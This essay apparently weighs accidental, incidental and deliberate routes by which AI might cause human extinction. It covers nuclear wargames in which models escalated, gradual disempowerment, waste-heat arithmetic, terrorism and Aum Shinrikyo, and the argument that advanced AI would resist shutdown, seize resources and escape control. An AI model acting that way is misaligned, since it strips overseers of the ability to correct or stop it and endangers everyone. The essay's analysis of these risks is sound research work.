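GPT-5.2 also escalated more under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one and in 17 per cent of those that didn't. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a government that had tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it too cautious.

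These results don't measure how likely a real war is. The models were playing roles in a contest with a winner, and the briefing for one side described a leader who liked taking risks. There were only twenty-one games. No humans played, so we can't tell whether people with the same instructions would have been more restrained, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. A real chain of command also includes people who can hesitate, as Petrov did.

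The games are better evidence about AI's advice, which is also where AI is closest to real decisions. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority as it adopts AI. It has concentrated on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, including in recent operations in Iran. A mistake in that work could reach a president as a confident paragraph in a briefing, even if no AI were connected to the launch controls.

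### What governments have promised

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, also treats it as only a starting point. Russia was not a party to the agreement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusively human control of nuclear command. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Pravda.Ru, which is not reliable enough to use as the only source.

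The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no time frame and announced no arms-control commitments, Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same day, Xi urged that AI remain under human control and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

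In late 2026, human control of nuclear launch is a principle with few practical measures to implement it. Cooperative agreements still have to turn it into what Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls "operational safeguards". Those safeguards will be hard to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals to keep launch systems physically separate from networks that run analytical AI, and to pass intelligence to command centres only through one-way links with human operators. Without such measures, a government could technically keep its promise of human control while giving an officer only a single number from a machine and two minutes to act on it.

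Some governments may see an advantage in giving up control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that an aggressor could also use automation to make a threat more believable, because the leader could not lose his nerve. They asked more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When the threat was automated, the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support giving up the defence of Estonia. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, which gives these figures, adds that most participants did not change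 their position. The effect is moderate, but it gives a government a reason to remove the safeguard that worked in 1983.

### Red lines that enforce themselves

A promise about nuclear launch would not prevent the drone war that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, though it could matter if the war turned nuclear. In their story, automation lets each country mine, farm and manufacture for itself, so countries trade less and have less to lose from fighting. Software commands the millions of drones that guard the borders, because humans can't direct that many quickly enough, and leaders program their red lines into it. Each automatic response crosses one of the other side's red lines, and the war spreads like an accident, but Critch and Tsimerman class it as intentional because it begins with an intent to kill.

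Whether such a system escalates out of control depends on how large each response is compared with the one before. If every response is 20 per cent larger than the last, the twentieth is 38 times the size of the original violation. If every response is 20 per cent smaller, the twentieth is about 1 per cent of the original, and the incident ends. On a quiet day the two sets of rules would look much the same, and neither side would know the other's settings. Human commanders might take weeks over twenty exchanges, which would give somebody time to telephone the other side, but drones might complete them in an afternoon.

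The story is weaker on why nobody stops the process. Critch and Tsimerman say that reversing it is practically difficult and makes leaders look weak. Fear of looking weak may well explain a delay of days, but it is a much less convincing reason for leaders to leave the drones on while their own people die. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the practical difficulty, which they don't describe.

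### Money, power and food

Automated trading rules have already reinforced one another and helped cause a sudden crash in the American stock market. On 6 May 2010 an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to the regulators, the futures market began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

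No single program in this "flash crash" had to malfunction. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events normal accidents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) explains that Perrow's theory concerns systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects the next. Minor failures can then combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if each component appears to work as intended.

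AI could bring the same pattern to electricity or food supply. If many operators relied on one model, they might all make the same mistake at once. A failure in one service can also cause a failure in another. A blackout cuts off the telephones, which slows the crews trying to restore power. Lorries stop, shops can't take payments, and false reports about where to find food make the shortage worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that problems a society could manage separately may do much more damage when they coincide, and that a country can still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them where they are needed.

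The flash crash was also unusually easy to undo, because exchanges could cancel thousands of the most absurd trades that evening. The harm from two weeks without water could not be reversed that way, and a long failure of this kind could kill a great many people in cities. It would be harder for such a failure to have the same effect worldwide, because countries run separate grids and can switch some services to manual control, and many farmers can feed themselves without any of this software. The AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 showed that containment can fail, but not that every other barrier would fail with it.

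### From a disaster to extinction

None of these accidents includes a step that kills everyone. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and RAND's researchers thought that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two questions apart with a simple identity. Applied to extinction alone, it gives

P(catastrophe and extinction) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

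where *Q* is the chance of avoiding extinction once the catastrophe has happened. Take the 1 per cent a year from the false-alarm example and assume, pessimistically, that every accidental launch leads to a full-scale war. If *Q* is 99.9 per cent, the risk of extinction by this route is 1 in 100,000 a year. If *Q* is 90 per cent, it is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured *Q*, and these values are only illustrations. But a tenfold change in the number of accidental wars would alter the answer less than the gap between these two guesses about the survivors.

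Accidents usually end, and survivors are much more likely to recover once the cause of a crash has gone. Critch and Tsimerman's drones are an exception, because they can go on fighting while the humans they were defending die out.

As RAND's report acknowledged, an accident could also contribute to extinction by leaving people less able to survive the next disaster. A war that spared New Zealand might still destroy the factories that make its vaccines, the laboratories that would identify a new disease and the ships that bring its fuel. A plague that today's world could contain might then kill a much larger share of the survivors. Governments that had lost most of their officials might also hand essential work to whatever AI systems were still running, and later have nobody who could take it back.

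## Checking the incidental route: extinction as a side effect

The Xerces blue was a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. As people built houses over the dunes, the plants its caterpillars ate disappeared, and by the mid-1940s the butterfly had died out. Nobody had set out to exterminate it, and nothing had malfunctioned. On the incidental route to human extinction, AI would similarly destroy what humans need to survive while pursuing some other goal.

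The comparison makes human extinction look easier than it would be. The Xerces blue lived on one strip of coast and fed on a few plants, and habitat loss wipes out species like that most easily. Humans live on every continent and eat almost anything. So do rats, which thrive in cities. Destroying the habitat of such a species would require using up or spoiling nearly the whole planet. People also notice when someone builds on their fields, and they can vote, sue or fight. Anyone who expects incidental extinction has to explain how the loss could become global and why resistance would fail.

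The two main suggestions are that an economy run by and for machines might outbid people for land, energy and food, and that industrial growth might change the environment beyond what people can survive.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses coffee to explain why the economy serves people. Customers in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want their money, and the customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

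Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without constant policing. Even a dictator who ignores elections needs his secret police to come to work. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence protects people more than votes and boycotts do, and that we underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect if AI removes the dependence on people. It can happen without a revolt, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A firm whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets software decide. Young people stop training for jobs they expect software to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them and gives firms another reason to buy software. The early signs may also mislead people.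 In the researchers' simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

Economists have a standard objection, comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or pack 100 parcels in an hour, and a person can write one report or pack ten parcels. The system is better at both, but it gives up one report for each parcel it packs, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Both gain if the person packs and the system writes.

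That is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If firms can run as many copies of the system as they like for a dollar an hour each, packing a parcel costs them one cent, and nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour. If checking her work costs more than that, nobody will hire her at all. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Whether a person could live on ten cents an hour depends on the price of food, which depends on who else wants the land.

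### Owners, voters and time

As wages shrink, governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies. Political scientists already study "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and need little from their citizens. According to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty for this reason. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens little say but spend much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Those two countries suggest that a state can ignore its citizens' views and still provide for them. But their rulers also need human soldiers and police, which a government with automated forces would not.

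Voters might prevent that outcome. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), legal scholars who propose a new kind of company for AI agents consider the worry that such companies would come to control much of the economy. They reply that humans will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax the companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who live on government payments have lost economic leverage over the government while it has gained leverage over them, so they can now influence it only by voting. Politicians may meanwhile rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, so elections could go on as before but have less and less effect on what the government does.

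Even the owners of the machines might not be safe. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. This is a good analogy for losing power but not for extinction, because the aristocrats did not starve and some of their descendants still own the land.

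Culture might not protect people either. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them. If AI systems also produce and spread ideas, a harmful one could outlast its human believers. Losses in one area also worsen losses in other areas, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Governments that hold back risk falling behind others.

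All this would take years, which should leave time to reverse it. Jedlička (2026) centres his critique on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people, he argues, interpret what is happening to them, organize and push back. He borrows a historian's image in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

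Jedlička is right that the slide Kulveit and colleagues describe looks too smooth, although they do discuss resistance. They list taxes on AI revenue and laws requiring human oversight, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. They also argue that automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring, since he expects the approach of advanced AI to cause upheaval and doesn't show that the people resisting it would win.

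Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly distinguish delegation from disempowerment, since people often delegate decisions and keep the ability to take them back. Disempowerment becomes permanent, by their test, only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. For example, one could ask whether anyone could still run the tax office without the software. The answer may change as the last people who know how to do it retire.

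### Sudden and slow catastrophes

Kulveit's scenario is one of several in which the outcome is decided gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

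This distinction concerns how the catastrophe unfolds, not whether anyone intends it. Bostrom's paper-clip maximizer is a decisive catastrophe even when the deaths are a side effect. Gradual disempowerment is slow, but it may not need a final shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a "perfect storm" in 2035. Fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed trust, AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile, and hackers can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

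She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not how it would kill everyone in them, and Covid-19 killed well under 1 per cent of humanity. Her scenario ends in possibly irreversible collapse, which would be an existential catastrophe, but she describes nothing that would kill the survivors.

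### From powerlessness to death

Disempowerment doesn't have to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their say over civilization's direction. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are still well off, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy.

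In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become more expensive even while entertainment is almost free. Firms may also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because other customers pay better. People would start dying at this stage. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they describe the loss of power in much more detail than the deaths. Chin's flowchart of their scenario stops where people can't afford to meet their basic needs. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he says he thinks humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

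Critch and Tsimerman do continue their story to the point of mass death. In their scenario, humanoid robots become common as assistants from 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People grow fond of them because they listen patiently and keep secrets, and some countries grant them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow their AI advisers, and later AI systems run for office themselves. In 2030 fleets of unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all valuable work and outnumber humans as customers and voters.

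By this point the humans have lost their jobs and their majority, but they still have food. That changes when, in region after region, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect robots. The humans protest without success, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Once farming has been abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining people die within a few years.

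Rough arithmetic suggests that energy use would have to grow about 32-fold before solar panels needed an area equal to all the world's cropland. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. If a square metre of panels delivered 40 watts on average, day and night, which is optimistic, supplying 20 terawatts would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain or 3 per cent of the world's cropland. Even if energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take 13 years to reach 32 times today's level, and builders would presumably start with deserts.

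Stranger still, the unionized robots in the plot pledge their earnings to charity, yet nobody seems to spend that money on food for humans. A person needs about 120 watts of food energy, so 8.3 billion people need about 1 terawatt, one-twentieth of present energy use. Growing the food takes much more energy, as well as land, but an economy 60 times the size of today's could probably feed everyone with a small part of its output.

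Duvenaud replies, in the same interview for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, that keeping people alive could be "cheap" and still not seem "worth it" to whoever decides. The resources that keep one person alive might instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Keeping "legacy humans" would then look irresponsible. People living on a basic income would have little to bargain with, and he expects many of them to become full-time activists competing for larger payments.

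This could explain why a government cuts its payments, but extinction requires everyone who could help to stop permanently. A few thousand people could probably keep the species going, so one benefactor who owned an island and kept supporting people there might be enough. Horses survived as a species after people stopped needing them for work, partly because some people like horses.

Rising prices also can't displace everyone. A family that owns its field and eats what it grows doesn't need a wage, and nobody can outbid it for land it refuses to sell. To remove such people, someone must take the land by force or by law, or make it barren. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the danger that competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and that people may be too weak to defend their property rights. Extinction through markets would therefore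 eventually require expropriation. It can still be a side effect if those who take the land want only the land, but much of its plausibility depends on whether human governments and courts still have power by then.

Critch is far more pessimistic than this. In a 2024 post quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. The story he wrote with Tsimerman can't support that estimate.

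### How much heat is too much?

The second mechanism would also threaten the family that has its own field. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so 20 terawatts comes to roughly 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the roughly 240 watts per square metre the Earth absorbs from sunlight. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) examine what happens to a planet if its waste heat keeps growing.

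Take 2.4 watts per square metre as a marker, which is 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight and 60 times today's waste heat. If energy use grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, the time needed is

*t* = ln 60 / ln(1 + *g*)

At growth of 3 per cent a year, that gives about 140 years, and at 30 per cent about 16. The calculation assumes that growth never slows and that all the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fission or fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. At 1,200 terawatts, the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would last only about a year.

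The world economy has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year in recent decades. Growth of 30 per cent would be unprecedented and would double the economy every 2.6 years. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on robots that build more robots, tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year with present physical technology if AI did the thinking. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

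Reaching 2.4 watts would not end humanity. The planet would have to warm by only about 0.7 degrees to radiate the extra heat away. Feedbacks such as additional water vapour might raise that to nearly 2 degrees, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. This would do great harm, but people could live through it. The levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam examine for serious damage to a planet's habitability are 6, 12 and 42 degrees, and the worst outcome they consider is the loss of liquid water. The same simple calculation, without feedbacks, gives these times:

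| Warming | Waste heat per square metre | At 3 per cent a year | At 30 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 degrees | 2.4 watts | 140 years | 16 years |
| 6 degrees | 21 watts | 210 years | 24 years |
| 12 degrees | 43 watts | 240 years | 27 years |
| 42 degrees | 174 watts | 280 years | 32 years |

Feedbacks would make the changes in the lower rows happen sooner, though even 12 degrees of warming might leave people alive near the poles. The time between a problem that people could survive and one that might kill most of them is a century at the slower rate and eleven years at the faster rate. Eleven years might not be long enough to settle an argument that began when the first effects appeared.

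Solar power adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back into space, and Balbi and Lingam estimate that solar still adds at least about 30 per cent as much heat. Switching to solar would therefore delay the outcome in each row of the table by about 41 years at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. It would also bring back the problem of land, because even at an optimistic 40 watts per square metre, 1,200 terawatts of solar power would need 30 million square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Africa.

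The operators of a machine economy would have reason to limit the heat, since computers need cooling. But chips can work at temperatures that would kill a person, so the operators might allow much more heat than people could survive. They could also move the hottest industries into space.

Some pollutants, such as the long-lived greenhouse gases that worried RAND's researchers, could make the Earth uninhabitable with far less industry than this. RAND imagined an AI releasing them on purpose, but factories that people could no longer regulate might release them as waste.

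## Checking the deliberate route: people who use AI to kill

Killing on a vast scale, or destroying what a population lives on, has always needed many people, any of whom might refuse, tell someone or do the job badly. In March 1945, with the war lost, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of the factories, railways, bridges and stores that Germans would need to survive afterwards. Much of this destruction never happened. Many officers, officials and factory managers ignored the order, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, worked against it, though he later exaggerated his part. AI makes the deliberate route easier to the extent that it can do the work that once needed so many people.

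Conscience is an unreliable part of this protection. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told nearly 500 men to shoot Jewish villagers in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. The need for many accomplices may protect people better, because a plot with hundreds of helpers takes longer and somebody is more likely to talk. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes a radical environmental group called RISE that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The plot collapsed in 1972, when recruits went to the police.

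AI could replace some of these helpers sooner than others. Software can already help with planning, and drones can do some of the fighting, but people still run the mines, factories and power stations that a long campaign of killing would need. An AI might also refuse to help, because developers train their models to turn down requests for help with murder. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also see what users ask for and report them. Those checks fail if the killer controls the model. A government or an AI company could get that control most easily, but anyone could get it by downloading a published model and stripping out its safeguards.

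### Governments that need fewer soldiers

*Who shapes global risk* points out that the power to influence global risks usually lies with very few groups. The governments of large states are the most obvious of them. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates war as the biggest threat from people's use of very powerful AI. Martin admits that the ratings rest on intuition, but gives reasons for this one. New technology has often done its worst damage in war, and AI could speed up the development of weapons. If leaders also believe that whoever builds the best AI first will dominate for good, a war to prevent permanent defeat looks more worthwhile. Leaders would choose to fight such a war, whereas automated escalation could start one that nobody wanted.

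A government that replaced its soldiers with machines could also massacre its own citizens without asking anyone to fire on their neighbours. But each government rules only part of the world, so to kill everyone it would first have to defeat or deceive all the others. Martin considers a permanent worldwide dictatorship separately and thinks it less plausible than a catastrophic war. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, because its subjects would still be alive.

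### A company with its own army

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, AI companies learn in 2025 to automate most of their own research. By 2027 humanoid robots can do almost any human job, and by 2029 privately owned fleets of them mine and manufacture everything needed to make more robots. The companies can also defend themselves. Governments feel threatened but can't agree on laws. Employees begin to see their company as their protector. Those who dislike this resign, leaving fewer and fewer people inside who would object to anything the company did.

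Then foreign spy drones enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. When its government tries to bring it under control, the company responds with a secret cyberattack, and the government sends in the military. Robotics companies elsewhere become afraid, and several civil wars break out at the same time. One company secretly has its robots develop a pathogen, along with a vaccine for its staff. In desperation, it releases the pathogen and tries to use the vaccine to bargain. This fails, and most of humanity dies within months.

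The story depends far more on the robots than on the quarrel, because the robots don't refuse orders or tell anyone about them, and they do skilled work that would otherwise require a large staff. The story's dates were too early, since AI companies did not automate most of their research in 2025, but the same events could happen later. It is harder to believe that governments would do so little for so long, because robot fleets that supply themselves need land, mines and electricity, which governments can see and usually control.

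The ending also leaves survivors. The company's employees have the vaccine and robots to work for them, so they would be unusually well equipped to carry on. Humanity would go extinct only if the vaccine failed or something else killed the employees.

### A few people with a rehearsed plan

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, firms sell cheap, realistic simulations of the world, and some customers use them to commit atrocities for fun and compete on leaderboards. Wiping out humanity becomes a popular joke, and then some people start to mean it. Some want revenge for genocide or damage to nature, while others want to make room for AI, end human suffering or feel the greatest power they can imagine. Several groups rehearse a worldwide attack, training both themselves and their AI systems until they have solved every problem they can find, and then carry it out.

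Attackers can use the simulation to find mistakes they would otherwise need experts to spot. But rehearsal helps only where the simulation is accurate, and this one would have to be right about technology, police forces and frightened crowds all over the world. Defenders could also use simulations to rehearse.

Unlike the story about the company, this one doesn't involve robots or self-sufficiency. People willing to die with everyone else don't need an economy to support them afterwards, but they would still need something to find the remaining survivors once they were dead. Critch and Tsimerman attribute the deaths to the attacks and "ensuing conflicts", which would be unlikely to reach every remote island.

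### Aum Shinrikyo

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. A person acting alone has little chance of succeeding, but a group needs a belief its members can share. Some sects believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, and some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease. A strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, could also lead someone to conclude that ending all human life would be kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

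The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that grew out of a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, uses its findings to explain why the sect's biological weapons failed. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the sect's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary election.

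By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. Only about a dozen people carried out the crimes, while other members helped in the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making. None of the biological attacks appears to have harmed anyone. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

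Bleek thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to its biological failures as the difficulty of the task did. Its members lacked the practical knowledge that comes only from doing such work, and they had short attention spans, also looking into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. A later group might be more competent, and an AI adviser might help it understand its mistakes. Aum's secrecy was also poor, but leaks protect people only if somebody follows them up. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

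Even Aum did not aim at extinction. Asahara expected his followers to survive, and 10,000 people living together would probably have been enough to continue the species. RISE also planned for survivors.

After Aum, several senior public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back at these predictions roughly 25 years after the sect was active, and by then nothing on the predicted scale had happened. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of terrorist catastrophe, although terrorists in those years did not have capable AI.

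Biology provides the best test so far of whether AI can supply the missing practical knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models during eight weeks of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and because it tested models from mid-2025, it doesn't show how much later ones help.

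### When more people have the means

In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the philosopher Émile Torres asks readers to choose between two worlds. In the first, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world, while in the second, only one such weapon exists and a quarter of the population can use it. The first might be the better choice if everyone in it were peaceful, even though the second sounds safer.

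The danger depends on how many people have both the wish and the means. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could (all numbers in this example are invented). If *n* people have the means and a share *q* of them have the wish, the expected number with both is *n* × *q*, and the chance of at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| People with the means | Expected number who also have the wish | Chance of at least one |
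|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 10 million | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9 per cent |

The share of people who want to kill everyone is the same in every row. It would have to fall by a factor of a thousand to offset a thousandfold increase in access.

The calculation assumes that people with the means to commit mass killing are as likely as anyone else to want to. Until now they have probably been less likely, because the necessary skills take years of work and most people who acquire them have careers to lose. Amodei worries that AI will weaken this protection. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argues that AI that makes mass killing easier might help unskilled, disturbed people most. AI might also make more people want to kill. Several threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026)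 that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning, though OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm.

But a person with the wish and the means may still fail. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded and each of the ten people in the last row tried once, the chance of a success would be about 1 per cent. Defenders would have AI too, and governments would probably restrict access after the first serious attack. The number of people with the means also depends on how much harm we are counting. A weapon that 100 million people could use, but that killed a thousand people each time, would be terrible without threatening the species. Probably nobody has the means to cause extinction at present. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the likelihood that terrorists would destroy humanity or civilization "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but warned that AI might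 lower the barriers considerably.

### Most killers want to survive

People who seek enormous power usually want to enjoy it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think Hitler and Stalin would very probably have tried to rule the whole world if they could have, and point out that this would not have required killing everyone. Extinction would leave a conqueror with no one to rule and a blackmailer with no one to pay. Most people who might use AI to kill on a vast scale would therefore cause extinction only by killing more people than they intended.

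An overshoot requires a serious mistake about where the killing will stop. The attacker might trust a vaccine that fails, or underestimate how strongly an enemy will retaliate. AI could make such mistakes more likely even if it gave good advice, because a ruler who no longer needed officials would also lose the people who might have told him he was wrong. It is therefore risky to look only for people who want extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, suggests combining the study of would-be destroyers with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe.

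Small groups could do more harm than they intended because of how governments react to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine that after a major attack, a government might ban research that scientists would later need to stop a natural pandemic. It might also hurriedly remove the safeguards from a superintelligence and send it to hunt down the terrorists. The attackers would need little capability and no wish to end the world, but much else would have to go wrong. In the second case, the danger would come from an AI that the government could no longer control.

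## Checking the deliberate route: AI systems that act against people

An AI that escapes its operators' control is dangerous only if it then does harm, which nobody would have told it to do. The usual argument that an advanced AI would nevertheless act against people has five premises:

1. AI will surpass people at planning and research.
2. Training gives AI systems goals that developers can neither specify precisely nor verify.
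3. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that has plenty of resources and that nobody shuts down.
4. People stand in the way, because they need the same resources and can shut the system down.
5. A sufficiently capable system could overcome them.

If all five are true, a capable AI whose goals leave out human welfare would have a reason to disempower or kill people and the means to do it. But goals that nobody can verify may still be good, so anyone who expects disaster also has to explain why those goals would probably leave people out. Much of the disagreement is about this step. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* calls disaster likely only "by default", meaning that today's development methods would lead to it unless someone took specific countermeasures.

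### From a chess robot to a book about extinction

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and collect resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program it to do these things, because each would help it win at chess. They are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money.

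In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined this idea with the claim that a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. If he is right, a more intelligent paper-clip maximizer would be better at making paper clips, but its intelligence would not lead it to conclude that people matter more than paper clips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence trained by anything like present methods would have strange preferences of its own, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part of the book makes the case, the second tells a story of how the disaster might happen, and the third discusses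 what to do.

The argument doesn't assume that an AI would hate people or be conscious. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter version of the argument, compares a superintelligence with Stockfish, the leading chess program. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and it finds a new plan whenever the opponent blocks the old one. A "goal" here means an outcome that a system keeps steering towards like this. The Future of Life Institute (2015) wrote that an AI could endanger people with "no malevolence or even consciousness required". Someone who believes that computers will never have minds can therefore still accept all five premises.

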